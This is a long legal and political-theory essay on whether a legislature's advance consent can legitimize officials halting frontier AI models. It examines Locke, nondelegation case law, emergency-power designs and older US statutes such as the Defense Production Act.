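McCubbins, a political scientist, describes the contractarian view that coercion is legitimate only when it rests on the consent of the governed, expressed through an elected legislature. That view supports the legislature's authority over AI models but makes it harder to explain how an unelected official could acquire the same authority.

John Locke made the classic argument against delegating the power to make laws in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He argued that the people agree to obey laws made by the representatives they chose. They grant those representatives power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so the legislature cannot hand lawmaking to anyone else. Locke also wanted governments to rule by standing laws that people can know beforehand, not by sudden decrees.

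An official who orders a halt to one model because it met a trigger stated in the law does roughly what Locke expected an executive to do, so the order is not obviously lawmaking. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to the transfer of lawmaking power that Locke forbade when it lets the Secretary redefine every year which companies the law covers.

Legal scholars disagree about how much Locke's rule excludes. In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that an official who acts within the terms of a statute is always exercising executive power. On their reading, Locke only barred a legislature from letting outsiders vote in it. Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash reply, in *Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, that this reading ignores Locke's repeated claim that only the people's chosen legislators may make rules for them.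 Alexander and Prakash seem right as a matter of democratic principle. A statute consisting only of the words "the Secretary may restrict any model" would satisfy Posner and Vermeule, but elected legislators would have decided only who was in charge of AI.

*Delegation at the Founding* (Mortenson and Bagley, 2021) argues that Locke forbade only a permanent transfer of power, and that a legislature may therefore lend a power it can take back. It points out that the people had already delegated lawmaking to their representatives. James Wilson, one of the first justices of the US Supreme Court, wrote that the people could do so "for a certain period, on certain conditions, under certain limitations". Wilson was describing a grant from the people to a legislature, not from a legislature to an official, but the same terms would suit a statute on halting AI models.

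Congress may find it hard to take back a power it has granted. Wurman objects in *Nondelegation at the Founding* that a US president can veto any bill that would reclaim the power. Representative John Randolph made the same objection in 1803 to a law that gave President Jefferson full power over the Louisiana Territory. The objection also applies to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which has no sunset, so a later Congress that regretted granting the power might have to override a veto to end it. If the section had a sunset, the president would keep the power past that date only if Congress agreed to renew it.

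In the chapter on prerogative in his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that the executive may act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. He reasons that a legislature is usually "too numerous, and so too slow" for quick action and cannot foresee every danger. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A government could use the same reasoning to defend an emergency halt without any AI statute.

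Locke lets the executive use prerogative, the power to act without a law, only until the legislature can conveniently assemble, so it might justify a halt of days but hardly one of months. He also finds "no judge on earth" to settle a dispute between an executive with this power and a legislature that meets only when the executive calls it. He writes that people who have suffered under bad rulers may define the power by law, and that this takes nothing from the ruler that was rightfully his. A pre-authorization can be understood as a law of this kind, which keeps the speed of prerogative but adds limits that a court can enforce.

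### How much the legislature has to choose

In 1975 the legal scholar Richard Stewart coined the term "transmission belt model" for the traditional account of how an official's act carries a legislature's authority, as Fisher and Shapiro (2020) recount in *The Narrowing of the Administrative Law Imagination*. Under this model, an agency applies the legislature's instructions to particular cases, and courts check that it adds none of its own. Stewart thought the model had broken down because many statutes gave agencies too few instructions.

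According to *The Resource Allocation Role of Reviewing Courts*, limited knowledge, changing conditions and political constraints typically prevent legislators from specifying what officials must do. Courts can review whether officials abuse the resulting discretion, but they almost never overrule an agency on that ground.

Critics of broad delegation think legislators also leave statutes vague on purpose. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that vague statutes replace law with bargaining between agencies and organized interests. The private letters that settled the Fable 5 dispute fit that description. Schoenbrod adds in *Delegation and Democracy* (1999) that vagueness lets legislators take credit for a law's benefits and blame the agency for its costs. The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously, he says, because members could vote for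 both clean air and jobs. They fought over few provisions, but they did fight over one that required carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90%, because it imposed a definite duty.

Section 8 does fairly well by Schoenbrod's standard. A member could move to change the threshold from 50 casualties to 10 or 500, and the other members would have to vote on it. The complaint about "acceptable body counts" is the kind of public argument he wants legislators to face. But the section sets no minimum probability, so members could support it without saying how small a chance of disaster justifies taking a model away from its users.

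Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, is the main defender of broad delegation. Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, argued that administrators should make political decisions, and he developed the case in a 1997 book that Schoenbrod quotes at length. Mashaw says that voters choose representatives for their general outlook, and that few would learn much from a vote on the wording of one clause. He argues that voters can hold representatives to account for voting for vague laws, and that they also choose the president, whose administration can adjust policy to what they want.

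Schoenbrod replies that voters don't need to read statutes, because newspapers report the floor fights over specific clauses. He considers the president a weak substitute for Congress, since voters must accept or reject everything a president does as a package. This last point has less force for AI than for most regulation. A halt that cut off millions of users in an afternoon would be far more visible than a rule on sulfur emissions, and a president might well lose votes over a bad halt, though that would matter less to a president in a second term.

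Schuck (1999), in a comment on Schoenbrod's work, argues that the breadth of a delegation is itself a legislative choice, and often the one that members of Congress and lobbyists fight over hardest. He also thinks that society has become too complex for legislators to predict the effects of detailed rules, and that citizens can take part more easily in agency decisions than in those of Congress. His argument about complexity is strong for frontier AI, but the one about participation is weak for emergency orders, because nobody outside the government and the developer would have a right to be heard before a provisional order under section 8.

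Courts often say that limits on delegation make government more accountable. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos concludes from empirical studies that this effect is real but small, and limited to certain voters in certain settings. A precise trigger is therefore unlikely to change many votes at the next election. The better reason to want one is that it makes legislators decide something a court can later enforce.

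### Vague triggers and unforeseen cases

A vaguer trigger makes it easier to show that an order falls within the statute, but it also means the legislature decided less in advance. Almost any restriction could be called "necessary and appropriate" under Article 93 of the AI Act, so a reader can learn little from that phrase about which restrictions Parliament and the Council wanted. An official who relies on a vague trigger may be acting lawfully and still be making the political decision alone.

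Every statute leaves some discretion, so requiring none would rule out delegation entirely. Candeub (2021) treats delegation as a matter of degree and argues that Congress should make the big decisions and leave the smaller, implementing ones to the executive. For an emergency power over AI, the big decisions would include what kind of harm justifies a halt, how likely that harm must be and how long the halt may last. Judging the evidence about one model is an implementing decision in this sense, even when much depends on it.

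Even a precisely worded statute may cover cases that legislators never imagined. For example, an order under section 8 would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. Members might vote for that clause to stop a developer from evading an order. But if a developer had trained all its newer products partly on those outputs, the same clause could halt its whole product line.

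Consent to a type of decision must cover some unforeseen cases, or no statute could apply to anything new. The neighbor with the key may enter because of a burst pipe even if the homeowner had only thought of fire, since the reason for handing over the key applies to both. By this test, the June 2026 letter goes beyond what Congress agreed to, even if access to a model counts as an export, because Congress passed the export law to control technology going to foreigners.

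The reason for a legislature's consent is hard to identify because several hundred legislators may support a bill for different reasons. Schuck calls legislative intent a metaphor and a necessary fiction. A statute can reduce the problem by stating its purpose and requiring the official to explain, in the written finding, how the order serves that purpose.

### Consent that goes stale

Richard Hooker, a theologian whom Locke quotes, held that people remain bound by what their society agreed to earlier unless the society revokes it. Otherwise every law would lapse when the legislators who passed it left office. But a later legislature's silence is poor evidence that it still agrees. Callander and Krehbiel note that legislators have great difficulty reacting to large shifts in conditions, let alone to gradual drift.

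Schoenbrod objects that relying on later repeal reverses the burden the Constitution sets. Supporters of a new rule normally have to win over both chambers, but an agency's rule survives if either chamber does nothing. As evidence he cites the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning agency rules. In the Act's first 18 months, agencies issued thousands of rules, but the Senate voted on one and the House on none. Congress has since used the procedure more, mostly to overturn the previous administration's rules in the months after a new president took office.

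Frontier AI makes the problem worse because what a law covers can change while its wording stays the same. Today, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only a few frontier models. If computing power becomes much cheaper, the same threshold could cover ordinary products from hundreds of small companies. A halt power that Congress meant for a few laboratories would then apply to a whole industry without any amendment to the law.

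Lowi proposed that every statute creating an agency's powers should expire after five to ten years. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years. Even five years is long for frontier AI, because Amodei's proposals for the technology changed within six months. A two-year sunset would require each newly elected House to vote on whether to renew the power, but a deadlocked Congress could let it lapse just before officials needed it.

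### Binding a later legislature

A statute passed in advance can look like an act of self-control. Legislators might decide a matter while they are calm because they fear that in a crisis they would panic or give in to an AI company's lobbying. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster analyzed people who restrict their later choices because they expect to choose badly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

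Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits of this sort in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compared them to the rules of grammar, which restrict what a speaker may say but also make speech possible. A democracy needs settled procedures before it can decide anything, so rules inherited from an earlier generation can increase its power. This argument fits emergency powers over AI well, because without a statute Congress could not halt a dangerous model within a day even if every member wanted to.

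Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only a moment of weakness, but citizens disagree about what is right even when they are calm, so a majority that entrenches its view is restraining its opponents more than itself. He also pointed out that a rope holds Ulysses mechanically, whereas under a constitution other people, such as judges, usually have to decide the question using their own judgment. Elster largely came to share the first doubt, accepting in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many constitutional limits are attempts to bind others.

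All three were writing mainly about constitutions, which are far harder to change than statutes. A later Congress can repeal an AI law, subject to the president's veto, so Waldron's complaint about entrenchment applies only in part. His point about judgment applies fully to a power to halt models, because an official must decide whether there is danger. A fixed waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would leave less to judgment, so it would work more like the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast.

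The idea of self-control therefore gives little support to a broad discretionary power. Supporters of such a power do better to rely on Holmes's argument that the statute makes a timely decision possible, and then show that the official's judgment has adequate limits.

### People who had no vote

Locke thought people could be bound only by laws made by legislators they had chosen. The June order took Fable 5 away from hospitals and researchers in Britain, where the public does not elect the US Congress. Young people and future generations will also live with decisions they had no part in authorizing.

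Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. Robert Goodin has argued for including everyone whose interests it might affect, which for a widely used model could mean most of the world. Others would include only the people whom a state coerces. On this narrower view, a US halt order coerces the developer but not British hospitals, which are like customers whose supplier has withdrawn a product. That may answer the question of authority, but hospitals that depended on the model would still lose access to it.

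British users would have no vote even if Congress decided on each model at the time, so their lack of consent isn't a particular objection to consent given in advance. They would also have no vote in a decision to leave a dangerous model online, though an attack using it could reach them as easily as it could reach Americans. A statute can reduce the harm to people abroad, for instance by requiring officials to warn allied governments and to consider exemptions for hospitals.

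### Whether a halt is easier to authorize than a release

Prior consent can plausibly justify a halt more easily than a permission, because a halt leaves the legislature able to decide later. Officials can lift a mistaken halt, as they did with Fable 5 after less than three weeks, so they exercise the legislature's authority only temporarily. But if an official wrongly permits the release of a model that makes a deadly attack possible, no later decision by the legislature can undo the deaths.

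The reply is that halts also do lasting harm. Customers who switch to a competitor may not return, and a start-up can run out of money in 45 days. A patient may die because a hospital lost a diagnostic tool, and that death is as permanent as one in an attack. Officials may also notice these losses less, since newspapers are more likely to report a disaster than a delayed cure.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the probability of the feared harm as well as its size. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage, about the minimum in section 8. The expected damage is $1 million, which could easily be less than the developer and its users would lose in a single day offline. If the chance is one in ten, the expected damage is $100 million, and a short halt might well be worth its cost. A legislature that authorizes halts without considering probability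 has therefore not decided whether it wants a halt in either case.

Permissions can also be temporary. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the government can allow a release and withdraw permission later, though it can't undo any harm done in the meantime. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The important difference between decisions is therefore how reversible they are. Permission to publish the weights of a very dangerous model needs clearer authority than a short halt or a limited release. The case for authorizing halts in advance also weakens as a halt continues, because the harm it causes grows and the legislature has more time to decide for itself.

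### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to limit how long emergency powers last. He was responding to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to the government's wish to detain suspects without the usual evidence. He would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is in session and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60%, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

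Ackerman argues that repeated votes make politicians and the press ask again whether the emergency is necessary. Requiring a larger majority each time also keeps a governing party from using a permanent emergency to win elections, because it soon needs its opponents' votes. An executive who expects to need those votes will use the power more cautiously from the start. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details", so the principle matters more than the numbers.

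For a halt order with a first extension of two months, Ackerman's rule would require a majority vote after the first week or two, 60% at a little over two months and 70% at a little over four. Under section 8, the Secretary would have to renew a final order for the first time by day 135 at the latest. By then, Ackerman's rule would require the votes of 305 of the 435 House members if all of them voted, while section 8 would not require any.

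Ackerman also wants the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and wants those committees to have immediate access to all documents. That would be useful for overseeing AI decisions, because a president's party has little reason to investigate whether the administration halted a model out of hostility to its developer. Section 8 would send each order to four committees, but the majority party normally controls those committees.

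Requiring rising majorities to renew emergency powers suits detention better than it suits restrictions on AI models. Ackerman expects the public's need for reassurance to fade after an attack, but a model that can help build a biological weapon doesn't become safer while it is offline. At the 80% stage, just over a fifth of legislators could put it back on the market by voting against renewal. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, also objects that limiting how long powers last leaves open the harder question of which powers the government should have.

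A simple majority would be a better rule for renewing a halt, because it would prevent a small minority from ending a justified order. Congress could still use Ackerman's idea that the burden should grow with time, by requiring stronger evidence at each renewal.

### A vote on the particular system

In May 2026, a month before the Fable order, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposed moving the legislature's vote to the time of the decision. The proposal concerns the government's own AI systems, not orders against private companies. Congress would forbid the executive from using AI for certain sensitive functions, which might include criminal investigations and domestic military deployments. To use a system for one of these functions, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan for the system, its safeguards and its permitted users.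 Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary statute approving that deployment.

O'Keefe argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice that goes into an AI system, but can much more easily assess claims about a specific system. He compares this assessment to Senate confirmation hearings, in which senators judge a nominee's record and character without a complete definition of good character. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

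The proposal that Congress vote before the government uses a new AI system seriously challenges prior consent, because it implies that legislators judge better once they know the facts. But the proposal works only because delay is safe by default. The government goes without the new system while Congress deliberates. If Congress had to vote before anyone could halt a dangerous private model, the model would stay online during the debate.

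O'Keefe, too, relies on prior consent where he thinks the risk is low. Under his plan, Congress would approve in advance the testing of systems for sensitive functions, along with classes of AI unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow systems built for limited tasks. He concedes that the main objection to his plan is gridlock in Congress. Part of his answer is a new expert office with separate staff for the majority and the minority. That office would be just as useful to members voting on whether to renew a halt.

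His method would suit private models where waiting is safe and a mistake would be permanent. Congress could reserve for itself any decision to allow publishing weights above a defined level of danger, and let officials decide on ordinary releases. Congress passes bills too slowly for a vote on every frontier model to be practical.

### When the argument holds

The argument that prior consent covers a later order is strongest when the order is short and reversible and the law's trigger specifies the harm and its likelihood. Legislators have already made the main political choice, and the official only has to judge whether the facts meet the trigger. The argument also requires that the official explain that judgment in writing and that a court be able to review it while the order is in force. Without an early ruling, nobody outside the executive has confirmed that the order falls within what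 the legislature chose.

Section 8 meets much of this standard for its first 45 days, except that it specifies no probability and allows access to a court only late. Later renewals depend increasingly on the Secretary's own authority, because Congress never votes on them. An order under the Kill Switch Act could be challenged in court sooner, but it has no end date, so consent to an emergency response would have to cover what might become a permanent ban. The case for prior consent is weakest for Article 93, because legislators neither defined the danger that justifies withdrawing a model nor limited how long the withdrawal may last.

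The power itself must also expire unless a later legislature renews it. Who receives the power may also matter. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, Froomkin (2024) worries more about broad powers that Congress gives directly to the president than about those it gives to agencies, because dividing executive power helps preserve Congress's supremacy. Section 8 names the Commerce Secretary, which divides executive power somewhat on paper. But the president can dismiss the Secretary at any time, so in practice Congress may be consenting to the judgment of whoever is president when the order is issued.

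## What US courts require when Congress delegates

Article I of the US Constitution places all federal legislative power in Congress, but courts have rarely used that clause to stop Congress from giving power away. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935. The Harvard Law Review's case comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) calls this limit, the nondelegation doctrine, "remarkably lax". A statute that defined the danger from AI models with reasonable care would probably survive a challenge. Officials who relied on an older law written for some other purpose would have a weaker case, because judges often read such laws narrowly, even where Congress could have granted the power.

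### Laws that take effect when the president finds a fact

Congress began authorizing emergency decisions in advance within a few years of its first meeting. An act of 1794 let the president impose an embargo, a ban on ships leaving port, whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". Justice Brett Kavanaugh cites the act in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The trigger was vague, but the president could use the power only while Congress was not in session, and any embargo ended 15 days after Congress met again. By contrast, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act defines the danger at length but never requires Congress to take over the decision.

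The Supreme Court first ruled on a conditional law of this kind in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each tried to stop the United States from trading with the other. Congress provided in 1810 that if one country stopped interfering with American ships, trade restrictions would revive against the other unless it did the same within three months. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped. The restrictions revived against Britain, and officials seized a cargo the *Aurora* had brought from Liverpool. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had let the president make law. The Court saw no reason Congress could not make its decision conditional on an event and let the president declare that it had happened.

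Madison's finding was probably wrong, because Napoleon's government had promised only a conditional repeal of its decrees and French forces kept seizing American ships. The ruling settled who could make the finding, but a law that depends on a finding of fact gives great power to whoever makes that finding.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods duty-free. The president had to suspend this treatment for any country whose duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court held that he was only an agent who determined when the event that triggered Congress's decision had occurred. Two justices disagreed on this point, with some reason, since deciding whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes judgment. But the law was easier to defend because Congress had fixed the duties that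 would apply after a suspension and required the president to act once he reached his conclusion.

### The intelligible principle

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which an importer challenged a tariff increase. The president had raised the tariff under a 1922 law that told him to adjust rates to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), argued that Taft was only summarizing the older cases on fact-finding, and that lawyers turned the phrase into a separate, looser test about two decades later.

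The two laws that the Court struck down in 1935 were parts of the same New Deal statute. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court rejected a clause that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress had not said when or why he should do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it rejected his power to approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, which Justice Benjamin Cardozo called "delegation running riot". New York poultry butchers had written their own code, which often made it a crime to let customers choose individual chickens. An AI law that let an official restrict any model, with no further guidance, would be open to the same objection.

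Congress drafted later laws more carefully, and the Court became more lenient. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) concerned a wartime law that let an administrator set maximum prices that, in his judgment, were "generally fair and equitable". A meat dealer who had sold beef above the limit challenged his conviction. The Court upheld the law because its standards were definite enough for Congress, judges and the public to tell whether the administrator had followed them. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers far fewer companies than wartime price control did and describes its target more precisely.

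### A stricter test without a majority

In *Gundy*, the Court came close to tightening the rule. A 2006 law required people convicted of sex offenses to register, but it left the attorney general to specify how it applied to more than 500,000 people convicted before it passed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the attorney general to register them as soon as feasible, and so considered the delegation "distinctly small-bore". Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, read the law as letting the attorney general register all, some or none of them, and change that decision at any time.

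Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote to uphold the law but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Kavanaugh had not taken part, but he later wrote in *Paul v. United States* (2019) that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration in future cases". Five justices might therefore have adopted a stricter approach.

Gorsuch's test still permits much delegation. Congress may set a policy and let officials fill in the details, or make a rule depend on a fact that officials find. It may also grant wide discretion over matters that fall partly within the president's powers, such as foreign affairs. Gorsuch would ask whether the statute limits officials to finding facts, and whether it states which facts to consider and the criteria for judging them. His most important question is whether Congress, rather than the executive, made the policy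 judgments.

In *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep the lenient test, with both Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects whatever is "sufficient" for the fund from telecommunications companies, with no numerical cap. Kagan's majority opinion said that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. Congress must also give more guidance when an agency can affect the entire national economy than when it settles a narrow technical matter. Kagan read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC may collect neither less nor more than the fund needs.

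Kavanaugh no longer saw a need for a stricter test because courts now control broad delegations by interpreting statutes for themselves and demanding clear authority for major powers. He also wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has "an even more limited role" in national security, which the government would surely cite in a case about AI and weapons. Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, argued that the fund failed even the lenient test and did not press the stricter one. By 2026 the coalition for a stricter test looked even weaker because Thomas, in Gorsuch's summary, maintained in a tariff case that Congress may hand most of its powers to the president without limit.

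### Whether "imminent catastrophic risk" is a fact

Section 8 should pass the lenient test comfortably. Its general policy is to prevent incidents of mass harm, and its boundaries include the casualty and damage figures and the list of things a model must do to qualify. A challenger could argue that halting a model that thousands of businesses depend on would affect the whole economy, so Congress should have given more guidance, especially on probability. But judges could still recognize an order that clearly exceeded the section, such as one halting a model for displacing workers or for the political views in its outputs.

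The challengers in *Consumers' Research* wanted a numerical limit on what the FCC could collect. Kagan replied that a law letting it collect up to $5 trillion would include a number but would not constrain the agency. By the same reasoning, Congress could meet this test without the numbers in section 8 by describing the harm in words, as long as the description excluded some harms.

The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug if the ban was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general first had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health, and a ban could last at most 18 months. The Supreme Court upheld the power unanimously. Justice Gorsuch cites *Touby* with some approval, because the Court seemed to treat the attorney general's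 task as essentially fact-finding.

Under Gorsuch's test, section 8 is harder to classify because "imminent catastrophic risk" combines three judgments. Whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent is a fact, which testers can investigate by comparing people who work with and without the model. The chance that someone will use that help to injure more than 50 people is a prediction, which evidence can inform even if it remains very uncertain. Whether that chance is large enough to be "material" is a policy choice, because it depends on how much benefit to give up for a little more safety.

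Under the bill, licensed auditors must weigh this trade-off by judging whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. Section 8, however, does not require the Secretary to consider benefits.

A court that wanted to uphold the section could borrow a meaning for "material" from elsewhere in the law. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The Secretary would then know what to weigh but not how much risk justifies a halt, because a disclosure rule only has to identify what investors would want to know.

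Section 8's use of "may" also makes it harder to defend under the fact-finding cases, because the Secretary can make the finding and still do nothing. In *The Brig Aurora*, the restrictions revived once the president declared the fact. A mandatory halt would fit these cases better, so the constitutional argument favors a more rigid design, but that rigidity would make an official's mistakes more harmful.

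Even so, section 8 would probably pass Gorsuch's test, though less easily. Gorsuch describes legislative power as the power to adopt generally applicable rules for private conduct, and an order against one developer's model mostly applies a rule that Congress has made. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court allowed the attorney general a similar choice about whether to act. Congress could make section 8 more likely to pass by adding a minimum probability. The AI Kill Switch Act is more likely to fail, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could redefine every year which companies it covers. Gorsuch objected to much the same power in *Gundy*, where the attorney general decided who the law applied to.

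### Halting first and holding the hearing later

A law that validly delegates power must also provide a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government takes away property, which usually means a hearing first. The Supreme Court explained the exception for emergencies in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Under a 1977 law, federal inspectors had to stop a surface mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public. A lower court held that mine owners were entitled to a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court reversed because protecting health and safety has long justified acting before a hearing, and because the law's criteria were specific enough to reduce the risk of error.

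The mining law defined imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could correct it. Section 8 has no such definition, but Congress could easily adapt this one. A risk from a model would be imminent if the harm could occur before the developer had time to fix the problem.

*Hodel* supports the Secretary's power to halt a model without a prior hearing, but it supports the wait that follows less strongly. Under the law in *Hodel*, a mine owner could ask for temporary relief, was entitled to an answer within five days, and could then go to court. Under section 8, the Secretary has 30 days to hold a hearing and decide, and no judge can review the merits until there is a final order. A court might accept the longer wait because evidence about a model is harder to assess than evidence of a collapsing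 slope, but it would have to go beyond *Hodel* to do so.

Congress has restricted court review more severely than this. Under the law in *Yakus*, a seller had 60 days to protest a price ceiling to the administrator and could then appeal to a special court. No other court, including one trying a seller for violating the ceiling, could consider whether it was valid. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the seller in the case had a fair opportunity to object and did not use it. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress could not require a court to convict someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule was lawful. In 1978 Justice Lewis Powell suggested that *Yakus* might apply only to wartime.

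Section 8 has a similar bar for final orders, but a developer can challenge those in a separate suit. Provisional orders pose the greater problem. Suppose an engineer deliberately keeps a model running on day 10 despite a provisional order to halt it, and the Secretary lets the order lapse on day 45. The government could still prosecute the engineer, who could face ten years in prison, even though no court would have had the power to decide whether the Secretary had adequate grounds for the order.

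In *Touby*, the Court allowed Congress to delay judicial review of temporary drug bans, partly because a defendant could challenge the ban at trial. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), it required some meaningful review of an administrative proceeding when the result plays a critical role in a criminal conviction. A judge would probably either let the engineer challenge the order or refuse to enforce the criminal penalty. The rest of section 8 could remain in force.

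### How much private auditors may decide

Courts are more suspicious when Congress delegates power to a private party. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could use government power against their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal companies only propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

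The fund in *Consumers' Research* raised the same issue, since a private company drew up the financial projections that determined what each carrier paid. Kagan found this acceptable because the FCC appointed the company's board, and the projections had no effect until the FCC approved them. The challengers argued that the FCC approved them without real scrutiny. Kagan answered that the only legal test is whether the agency has the final say, "regardless of how freely given" its approval is.

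The FRONTIER Act's auditors would stay within these limits because only the Secretary can issue an order. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers the matter to the Secretary. The arrangement would be constitutional even if the Secretary, lacking technical staff, followed every referral.

One option in Anthropic's June framework is legally less certain, because the government could act only if the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk. If neither did, the government could not act, but no private party would be restricted. That resembles *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court upheld tobacco inspections that could begin only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. But if Congress banned a model automatically whenever a private evaluator failed it, the evaluator would exercise coercive power with no official in control,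 as the coal producers had. Congress could avoid this by requiring an official to confirm each finding.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson has written that she doubts a separate rule against private delegation exists, because nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support one. No other justice joined her opinion, so drafters should assume that the rule applies.

### Stretching older laws to cover AI

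The major questions doctrine also limits the powers that officials can claim under existing laws. Courts require clear authorization from Congress, not just ambiguous wording, for a power of vast economic or political importance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion in loans.

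The doctrine's most recent major test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. That law lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court ruled 6–3 that these words do not authorize tariffs. The law lists nine kinds of action and mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and no earlier president had used it to impose any.

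The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning.

| Justices | Does the 1977 law authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to emergency laws |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | It is unnecessary here, because ordinary interpretation gives the same result |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs |

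The government argued that emergency laws should be read broadly because Congress wrote them for events it could not foresee. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also pointed out that under the government's reading, Congress would need a veto-proof majority to restrain the president. That part of his opinion had only three votes. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the major questions doctrine now appears "more tenuous", and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, regards its future as far from settled.

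An AI case would test that split. The government would describe a halt as a national security measure, and three justices already think the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, so the answer could differ where the president has some independent authority. A company challenging a halt would do better to rely on the statute's text, as all six justices in the majority did. The dispute over whether using Fable 5 counts as an export is a textual question.

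#### The Defense Production Act

Among older laws, officials would most likely try to interpret the Defense Production Act broadly enough to cover frontier AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Forcing a model offline would be a much more drastic step than requiring reports.

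A halt would have to rest on another clause in the Defense Production Act, one that lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The government could reasonably argue that this clause authorizes a halt. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts distinguished an earlier case in which the Court let the president impose fees on imported oil. The law in that case allowed the president to act "as he deems necessary", which Roberts called sweeping, discretion-conferring language, and the wording of the Defense Production Act is similar.

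However, the Act gives the president discretion over allocation, which means deciding who gets a scarce resource. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to restrict exports of masks and gloves so that American hospitals could have them. An order to halt a model, by contrast, would keep it from everyone. The Act also bars the president from using this power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Officials might try to halt a model indirectly by allocating its developer's data centers to military work. A court would probably ask whether the military needed the data centers or the government just wanted to shut down the model.

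The 1977 emergency law supports a halt a little better than it supported tariffs, since it expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions. But it requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States and property in which a foreigner has an interest. It also exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked a ban on TikTok in 2020. The law might support cutting off foreign users of an American model, but it would be a poor basis for taking the model away from Americans.

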